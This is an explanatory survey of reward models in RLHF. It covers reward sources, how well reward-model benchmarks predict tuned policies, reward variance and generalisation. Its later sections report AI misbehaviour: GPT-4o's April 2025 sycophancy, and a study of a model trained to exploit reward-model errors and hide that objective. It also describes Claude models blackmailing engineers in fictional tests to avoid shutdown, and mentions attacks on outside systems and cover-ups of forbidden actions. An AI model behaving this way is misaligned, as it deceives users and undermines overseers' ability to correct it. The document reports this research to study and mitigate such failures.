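Rubrics appear to work best alongside other rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment that used automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. Using both gave better results than using either alone.

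### What developers used in 2026

In published training reports, developers choose a different route for the reward for each kind of task. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company StepFun, is the most detailed example.

| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Logic, code and following instructions | Programs that apply fixed rules |
| Science and mathematics | A language model that checks the answer |
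| Tasks without a checkable answer | A generative reward model trained on preference data |
| Web search | A language model that checks whether the right entities appear |
| Research reports | A language model that marks each rubric item as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied |

Even for science and mathematics, StepFun found in an internal test that a language model checked answers better than a standard program, by 2.0% on average. For tasks without a checkable answer, the generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference answer. Its training loss has the same logistic form as an ordinary reward model's, so the reward still comes from preference data, though the model produces it through a written judgement.

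*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline similar to the one in *RM-OPD*, but for the policy itself. DeepSeek trained a specialist for each domain with its own prompts and rewards, then combined the specialists by distillation. This replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous model. According to Su and colleagues, Xiaomi and the developers of the GLM models also use this kind of distillation. These examples all come from Chinese developers who publish their methods, so they may not represent the whole industry.

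Reward learned from preferences remains most useful for conversation, creative writing and other work where neither a program nor a short list of criteria can identify the best answer. It can also matter when a program can check the result. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* points out that knowing an answer is correct doesn't determine how much to reward its style, consistency or length.

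## What a reward model's test score says about the model tuned on it

Tuning a policy on every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers usually choose a reward model using a test that takes less. These tests differ in which responses the reward model scores.

| Test | Responses scored | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy on held-out comparisons | Responses from the same source as the training data | Prompt shift and response shift |
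| Pairwise accuracy on a public benchmark | Responses by many other models to new prompts | The developer's own policy |
| Best-of-n selection | The starting policy's responses, especially the highest-scoring ones | Responses that the starting policy almost never writes |
| Tuning a policy | Whatever the policy writes during tuning | Other policies, other settings and longer runs |

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy tuned on it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

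### A benchmark that predicts best-of-n

*RewardBench 2* introduces a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users, so models are less likely to have trained on them. In the first five domains, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%. In the last, it must score every right answer above every wrong one, and it gains further credit if its scores differ less among the right answers than between right and wrong ones. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

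The researchers then had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses to each question from seven other test sets. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, generated the responses. The correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 performance was 0.87. Stronger models answered so many of the questions correctly that choosing among their responses made little difference, so the correlation may not hold for a strong policy.

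For the tuning test, the researchers used PPO to tune the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models. Before tuning, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below use different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight built on Tulu models, with familiar prompts | 55.5–68.5 | 51.2–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
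| One more of this kind, with a lower score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Three deliberately poor ones of this kind | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained only on other prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Among the eight reward models in the first row, the correlation between benchmark score and tuned performance is −0.22, and the one with the lowest score produced the best policy. Adding the four in the next two rows raises the correlation to 0.88. The benchmark score is therefore useful for spotting a very bad reward model but of little help in choosing between decent ones.

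The comparison may also hide some differences between reward models, because the researchers reported the best checkpoint for each one. A reward model that ruins the policy late in tuning can therefore look as good as one that doesn't.

### Reward models and policies with different origins

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, was also the best at choosing among 16 responses, but tuning on it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. This reward model was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with the Tulu policy and differs from it only in later training. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close the gap.

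The researchers did not tune the Tulu policy on reward models from a different family, such as Qwen, because PPO is harder to implement when two models tokenize text differently. They also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to responses from their own base model, but did not establish whether this caused the poor results. They advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

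### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every response correctly is optimal for it. Tuning also depends on how far apart the scores are.

In a simple example, a policy answers a prompt with a good response A 20% of the time and a bad response B otherwise. Two reward models both score A higher, one by 1 point and the other by 0.1. The policy's only adjustable parameter is the log-odds of A over B, so the gradient of the average reward is g · p(1 − p), where p is the probability of A and g is the score gap. Following this gradient without a KL penalty gives the results below, with training time in arbitrary units.

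| Score gap | Pairwise accuracy | Variance of the scores at the start | Time for A to reach 80% | Probability of A after 13 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.16 | 13 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.0016 | 130 | 24% |

The third column is the reward variance, or how much the scores vary across the policy's own responses to a prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that low variance slows tuning in general. The time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the initial variance to the power −1/3. In the example, the variance is 100 times smaller, so this lower bound is about 4.6 times larger, while the actual time is 10 times longer.

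A developer could fix the problem in the example by multiplying every score by 10. Rescaling is less useful when a reward model gives widely varying scores to responses the policy never writes and nearly equal scores to those it does write. Razin and colleagues prove that such a reward model can rank every response correctly and still take arbitrarily long to improve the policy. A reward model that gets almost every ranking wrong can improve the policy much faster if it scores one good response far above all others.

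The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose C and D are both excellent responses, and one reward model gives 1 point to C and nothing to any other response, while another does the same for D. For a policy that writes C 20% of the time and D 0.1% of the time, the reward variance is 0.16 under the first reward model and 0.001 under the second. This policy would learn faster from the first, but a policy with the two probabilities swapped would learn faster from the second.

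### Testing the effect of variance

Razin and colleagues tuned Pythia-2.8B, using an existing reward model as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold reward. The five differed in the share of prompts for which the compared responses came from the policy rather than from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between the gold reward's scores while keeping its rankings. They put all the rewards on the same scale so that the variances were comparable.

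| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

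Tuning on the sixth model raised the gold reward much more slowly than tuning on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, tuning on a proxy worked better than tuning on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

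The negative correlation partly reflects the choice of reward models, since one of the few tested was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs. When models were tuned on a proxy reward, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could eventually fall. Models tuned on more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

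In a second experiment, with four public reward models and several policies, the best reward model depended on the policy. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward for every policy, because high variance speeds up learning even when the rewards are inaccurate. The gold reward rose less because this reward model was too inaccurate.

### Errors that help

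Pairwise accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally bad, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some errors speed up tuning.

Suppose a policy gives a poor response 70% of the time, a mediocre one 29% and an excellent one 1%, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.155. If each response has its own adjustable log-weight, that weight initially grows at a rate equal to the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.29 × 0.345 ≈ 0.100 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 0.845 ≈ 0.008 for the excellent one, so tuning at first mostly favours the mediocre response. If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response 0, the average falls to 0.01 and only the excellent response gains weight.

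Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre responses can stall tuning for an arbitrarily long time. They also prove that errors on sufficiently rare responses make little difference during a run of limited length. The maximum probability that counts as sufficiently rare shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer. This is consistent with Fluri and colleagues' result that a rare, overrated response can eventually dominate the model's output. Shang and colleagues' proofs cover a single prompt and a simplified policy that follows exact gradients.

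In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, accuracy measures that accounted for the harm from each wrong ranking usually predicted the performance of tuned models better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still weak in some cases.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write out reasons for their verdicts, which developers can also test. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen3-8B on the verdicts of two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B (the larger reasoning model that Guo and colleagues trained). The two reward models' accuracies on three benchmarks were within 0.6 points of each other. The reward rose steadily with both, but the tuned model improved with Qwen3-14B and deteriorated sharply with RRM-32B.

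Lai and colleagues then compared the models' written reasons with reference explanations. On HelpSteer3, the reasons did not match the reference in 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. In one example, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but its written reason is that the reply has bullet points. A policy tuned on such verdicts could learn to use bullet points rather than to respond with sympathy.

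The fidelity score counts a verdict as correct only if the reasons match too. Across the three benchmarks, its correlation with the tuned models' performance was between 0.92 and 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. Much of that difference comes from one reward model, RRM-32B. The published results for the other six reward models give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the fidelity score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy.

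Rewarding a reward model for matching reasons as well as correct verdicts led to a better tuned policy than rewarding it for verdicts alone. Lai and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-14B with a reward for correct verdicts and another with a reward only when the reasons matched too. The policy tuned on the first averaged 59.4 on eight benchmarks and the policy tuned on the second averaged 61.7, up from 53.9 before tuning. Training on verdicts alone raised the reward model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%.

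Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, so the fidelity score partly measures agreement with that model. A valid reason that differs from the reference can also count as a mismatch. The test doesn't work on an ordinary reward model, which outputs only a number.

### Preferences of individual users

General benchmarks do not test whether a response suits a particular person. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,830 questions, each with criteria specific to the user who asked it. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that met the criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds high marks for general quality, but on the personal criteria the first kind averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

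The most accurate judge, Gemini-3-Flash itself, chose correctly in 72–76% of cases, depending on the subject area. Its accuracy rose to 98–99% when it was given the user's criteria. The standard test gives the reward model no information about the user, so it mainly measures how often general preferences happen to match personal ones. Adding the user's past questions lowered accuracy, but using a separate model to infer likely criteria from those questions first recovered the loss and often raised accuracy above the original level.

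The evidence is thin for Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark predicts tuned performance better than earlier personalised benchmarks. They tested six reward models with a policy of only 0.5 billion parameters. The benchmark's rank correlation with performance was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, but with six models it must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The reward model with the lowest accuracy came second in both tests. The best one, from the InternLM2 family, raised the Qwen policy's score from 0.14 to 0.33, so a reward model can improve a policy from another family.

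### Auditing reward models under small changes

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) test how well a reward model's preferences survive changes that should not matter. For each comparison, they calculate the model's confidence in the preferred response (its Bradley–Terry probability of winning) before and after the change. They divide the average fall in confidence by its standard deviation to get an effect size. To check whether the fall could be due to chance, they randomly flip the signs of the differences in confidence many times and count how often the result is at least as large as the observed one.

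The audit tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of change to their inputs. Five were changes to the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five were changes to the responses, such as synonyms or Markdown formatting. On chat comparisons, translating the responses significantly reduced the confidence of 22 reward models, while typing errors in the prompt did so for 11. Confidence was more stable for mathematics and code than for chat and safety. The audit can detect a weakness before it changes any rankings, but a reward model that loses confidence may still choose the right response.

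To test whether these weaknesses affect tuning, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low effect sizes and five with high ones. They tuned two policies on each, one under normal conditions and one with altered prompts and response styles, and GPT-5 compared each pair. Policies tuned under altered conditions won less often when the reward model's effect size was higher (a rank correlation of −0.88). Choosing reward models from the two extremes probably strengthened this correlation. The comparison shows how much the changes harmed each reward model's policy, but not which reward model produced the best policy.

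### Choosing a test

For best-of-n, a broad accuracy benchmark is a good first filter, after which developers can try the reward model on their own model and prompts. For tuning, a benchmark can rule out very poor reward models. Developers can then measure accuracy and reward variance on the policy's own responses, and do short tuning runs with the few remaining candidates. If the reward model writes out its reasons, checking them may reveal a problem that doesn't show up in its accuracy.

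Other uses need more specific tests. An audit of how scores respond to small changes suits products with messy inputs or many languages, and a personalised benchmark suits assistants that adapt to their users. RMGAP tests whether scores adjust to the style requested in the prompt. The method in *Poolwise* tests whether scores are comparable between prompts, which matters for data filtering.

No current test shows in advance how a reward model will score every response that tuning could make common. Exhaustive token search covers every possible answer only when the answer is a single token. If one in 100,000 responses is of a certain kind, a sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of including one, but strong tuning can make that kind common if the reward model overrates it. A short tuning run may end before such responses become common enough for anyone to notice.

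## How tuned models behave where the reward gave no guidance

Developers usually stop using the reward model once tuning ends. Unless they use best-of-n sampling, nothing scores the answers users receive, so the policy's behaviour on a new prompt depends on how the policy itself generalises from its training prompts.

The tuning objective averages the reward and the KL penalty over the training prompts, so it doesn't determine how the model behaves on any other prompt. The exact solution doesn't determine this either, because it treats each prompt separately. In practice, the same parameters produce every answer, so updates made on training prompts also change answers to other prompts, in ways the objective doesn't specify.

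Suppose every training prompt is a chat message, and an accurate reward model gives low scores to answers that help someone do harm. The policy could learn to refuse harmful requests in chat, to avoid causing harm in any setting, or to write whatever a reward model would score highly. All three get the same reward in training, but they differ when the policy controls a company's email account and could reach its goal by blackmail. The first doesn't apply there, the second rules out blackmail, and the result of the third depends on what the policy has learned about reward models.

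### RLHF and supervised tuning on unfamiliar prompts

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of tuned policies under prompt shift, using three versions of LLaMA 7B. The first had supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The second was also trained with PPO (β = 0.05) against a reward model trained on human comparisons. The third used the same kind of reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from the supervised model. GPT-4 compared each version's answers with reference answers.

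| Training task | Unfamiliar test | Order on the unfamiliar test | Smallest drop from the familiar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Summaries of news articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, supervised | About equal |
| Following instructions | AlpacaEval, a mixture of public instruction sets | RLHF, best-of-16, supervised | About equal |
| Following instructions | Prompts with several steps that build on each other | RLHF, best-of-16, supervised | RLHF |

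RLHF gave better answers than supervised tuning on every test, but its performance fell clearly less under distribution shift only on the hardest one. Direct comparisons were slightly more favourable to RLHF. The win rates of RLHF and best-of-16 against the supervised model were each about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions.

In the summarisation task, all three policies did worse on news articles than on Reddit posts. The reward model's pairwise accuracy was also lower on news, at 71.6% compared with 75.8% on Reddit, but annotators agree with one another less on news too, so the model may not have become any worse at judging summaries. Best-of-16 lost as much as the supervised model that wrote its candidates, which suggests that the loss came from the candidates and not from the reward model's choice among them.

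The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training algorithm. The RLHF policy started from the supervised model and was then trained further on information from human preferences that the supervised model never received. Its advantage could come from that information as much as from reinforcement learning.

Kirk and colleagues also found that RLHF had the drawback of making summaries less varied. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, and the RLHF policy's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the supervised model's, in both wording and meaning. Its summaries of different posts were slightly more alike too. Best-of-16 summaries of different posts were no more alike than the supervised model's on these measures, so using a reward model can't be the whole cause.

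A stronger KL penalty reduced both the quality of the summaries and the variety among summaries of the same post. Under the exact solution, it should have restored some of the lost variety, so the further loss probably comes from how PPO approximates that solution.

Later work suggests that this trade-off is at least partly avoidable. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a novelty bonus to the learned reward. On an unfamiliar test, the resulting policies gave more varied answers than ordinary RLHF policies and received higher average scores from GPT-4. In direct comparisons across four Gemma and Llama models, they won 22% to 33% of the time, which favours them only if many of the other comparisons were ties.

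*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also weakens the case that supervised tuning generalises worse than reinforcement learning. It attributes much of the problem to training data that repeats the same instructions, because a model can learn to react to the familiar wording without following the instruction itself. When the training examples included varied instructions and worked reasoning, supervised tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making benchmarks, including versions with changed instructions and harder problems.

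*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) gives a theoretical condition for such success, using a simplified model in which each type of problem can be solved by K methods. Supervised tuning generalises to a new mixture of methods, with error of order 1/K³, if each method in the mixture made up at least 1/log K of the training answers for that type. With 1,000 methods, the threshold is about 14.5%, so at most six methods per type can meet it. In the same simplified model, reinforcement learning explores and ends with a balanced spread of methods.

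That is the opposite of what happened to the Reddit summaries. One possible reason is that a reward for correct answers can score all valid methods equally, while a reward learned from preferences usually favours some styles over others. Neither later work tested rewards learned from human preferences, so they revise the general contrast between supervised and reinforcement learning more than the results for RLHF.

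### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains such updates with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and their relative weights affect what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added newer data.

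Each change to GPT-4o had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first account, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave its reward signals, but an example with invented numbers shows how two changes can each pass a test alone and fail when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 points below a frank one, and each of two new signals scores it 0.6 points above. If only one new signal is added, with 15% of the total weight, the flattering answer still scores 0.08 points lower overall. If both are added, with 15% each, it scores 0.04 points higher. With β = 0.1, tuning would cut the odds of the flattering answer by about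 half in the first case and raise them by about half in the second.

The update went through several kinds of test before release:

- **Offline evaluations**, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.
- **A/B tests**, in which a small number of users tried the new model, suggested that people liked it.
- **Expert testers** did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some of them were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. Some did report that its behaviour felt slightly off.

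OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Both the tests and the new reward signal depended on users' immediate approval, so an error in the reward signal could also raise the test results.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt (instructions the model receives with every conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It withdrew the whole update, not only the new reward signal. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results were good.

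The training signal was partly learned from human approval. But a thumbs-up rates a single answer, and OpenAI doesn't explain in its accounts how it turned these ratings into rewards or what the primary signal consisted of. It also doesn't distinguish whether the new signal directly favoured answers that fuelled anger, or whether the policy learned to be agreeable on ordinary prompts and this generalised to emotional conversations.

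OpenAI has since widened its testing to include observations of models in use and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* still treats evaluations as proxies, and describes how well they generalise to unfamiliar situations as a central research question. In one study it describes, models that often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were somewhat useful for comparing models.

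### From known reward errors to new ones

If a model is rewarded for agreeable answers, that reward is enough to explain why it is agreeable. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model trained to exploit certain reward-model errors would also exploit errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

They invented 52 errors and attributed them to a fictional Oxford study. In these stories, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate even when it doesn't belong, prefer Python code with unconventional variable names, and penalise advice to see a doctor. The experiment then had three stages:

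1. The researchers continued the pretraining of Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic articles, memos and transcripts that described all 52 errors.
2. They fine-tuned the model on example answers that exploited 47 of the errors, and removed examples where any of the other five could have applied.
3. They tuned the model by reinforcement learning on a simulated reward that favoured the 47 and was neutral about the other five.

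After the first stage, the model exploited the errors about as often as the original Haiku did. After the later stages, it exploited both the 47 trained errors and the five held-out ones much more often. Two other sets of held-out errors gave similar results.

A second test used errors that appeared in no training document. The prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favour unnecessary code blocks, and then asked about a different article. The tuned model sometimes added a code block to its answer. To check whether the model would adopt any preference it read about, the researchers also used articles that attributed such preferences to mathematicians, academic reviewers and others. The tuned model followed the preferences attributed to reward models more often. This difference was close to zero before the later stages of training.

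The documents described both chocolate in recipes and odd variable names as features that reward models score highly, and the two have little else in common. When Marks and colleagues skipped the documents and kept the rest of the training, the model showed much less of this behaviour. Knowledge from the documents had therefore connected the trained behaviours to the untrained ones. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain the untrained behaviours, so the researchers describe the model as having a general objective of scoring well with reward models. They define an objective by consistent behaviour across many settings, including unfamiliar ones, without requiring any particular internal mechanism.

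The setup was highly artificial, and its training signal did not come from human preferences. The documents stated each error, and the simulated reward was designed to favour them. The researchers also trained the model to hide its objective. They worry that in ordinary RLHF a model may know of systematic errors in its reward and come to pursue that reward, even if it knows enough to recognise what developers intended. The experiment shows that such generalisation is possible, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

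It also gives some idea of how hard the result is to detect. Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the cause in 1.5 to 31 hours of researchers' time. A fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, failed after more than 70 hours.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, using direct preference optimisation instead of reinforcement learning. They used a language model to judge how many of the fictional errors each answer exploited, then ranked the answers by that number. Pairing the highest-ranked answers with the lowest gave them preference data that did not record any person's preferences.

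The Llama model also learned to exploit held-out errors. Supervised tuning on the high-ranked answers alone made the model exploit them less than before. The researchers suggest that their filter left in some answers that could have exploited a held-out error but didn't, and that supervised tuning taught the model to imitate them. The difference may therefore come from a flaw in the data, so it isn't firm evidence that preference training generalises more broadly than supervised tuning.

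The result was much weaker for errors described only in the prompt. The preference for reward models' supposed tastes over other people's rose only slightly, with largely overlapping confidence intervals, compared with a rise of 11 percentage points for the Haiku model. The evidence for a general aim is therefore stronger for errors described in the training data than for errors described only in the prompt.

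### Training on reasons and principles

If the text a model is trained on can spread bad behaviour to new cases, it might also spread good behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Teaching Claude Why* after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down.

When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its data for teaching harmless behaviour was chat conversations without tools. The researchers concluded that this preference training left a gap in autonomous tasks, where the model fell back on patterns from pretraining, such as stories about dangerous AIs. In one scenario, the model misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, as would be expected if the safety training had become attached to the Claude character. Further reinforcement learning on harmlessness reduced the misbehaviour, which is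 evidence against such training having caused it.

Researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like those in the test, keeping only answers in which the AI did not take the unethical option. They then generated answers using extra instructions that encouraged open reasoning about values, and removed those instructions before training. In a third dataset, users rather than the AI faced the ethical dilemmas and asked for advice, and Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

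| Training data | Average misbehaviour on three fictional tests |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with reasons (about 30 million tokens) | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, scaled up to about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |

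The advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 as many tokens, although it was much less similar to the test. The model trained on it also did better than the others on a broader automated audit. "Reasons" here means the explanation shown to the user, since all these datasets left out hidden reasoning.

The comparison doesn't prove that reasons alone made the difference. The extra instructions and the final rewrite could also have improved other aspects of the answers, and the drop from 19% to 1% shows how much the quality of the writing mattered. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

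Most of this training did not use a reward learned from preferences. When the researchers used Anthropic's RLHF preference model to select answers to the similar scenarios, the result was worse than the 15% they reached by filtering with a prompted language model. They think the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in such situations, so scoring more answers with it would not have helped.

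The researchers also trained a model on texts about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well, none of them aimed at the test scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

Varied training data also helped in reinforcement learning. The researchers added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model didn't need to chat prompts containing harmful requests, without changing the requests themselves. Mixing these prompts into training produced a small but significant improvement on the autonomous scenarios. As in the supervised experiments with varied instructions, a policy trained on a behaviour in only one format may learn to produce it only in that format.

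Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This assessment covers alignment training in general, not specifically rewards learned from preferences. It comes from a statement of research priorities rather than a controlled comparison, but the team has investigated real cases of misbehaviour, including attacks on outside computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

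Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report more encouraging results. They had AI agents design training methods for ten known problems, including sycophancy and deception, and choose among the methods by their scores on safety benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

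These findings can both be right, because all ten problems already had public benchmarks that the agents could optimise against. A fix can look complete on a familiar test but generalise poorly. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.
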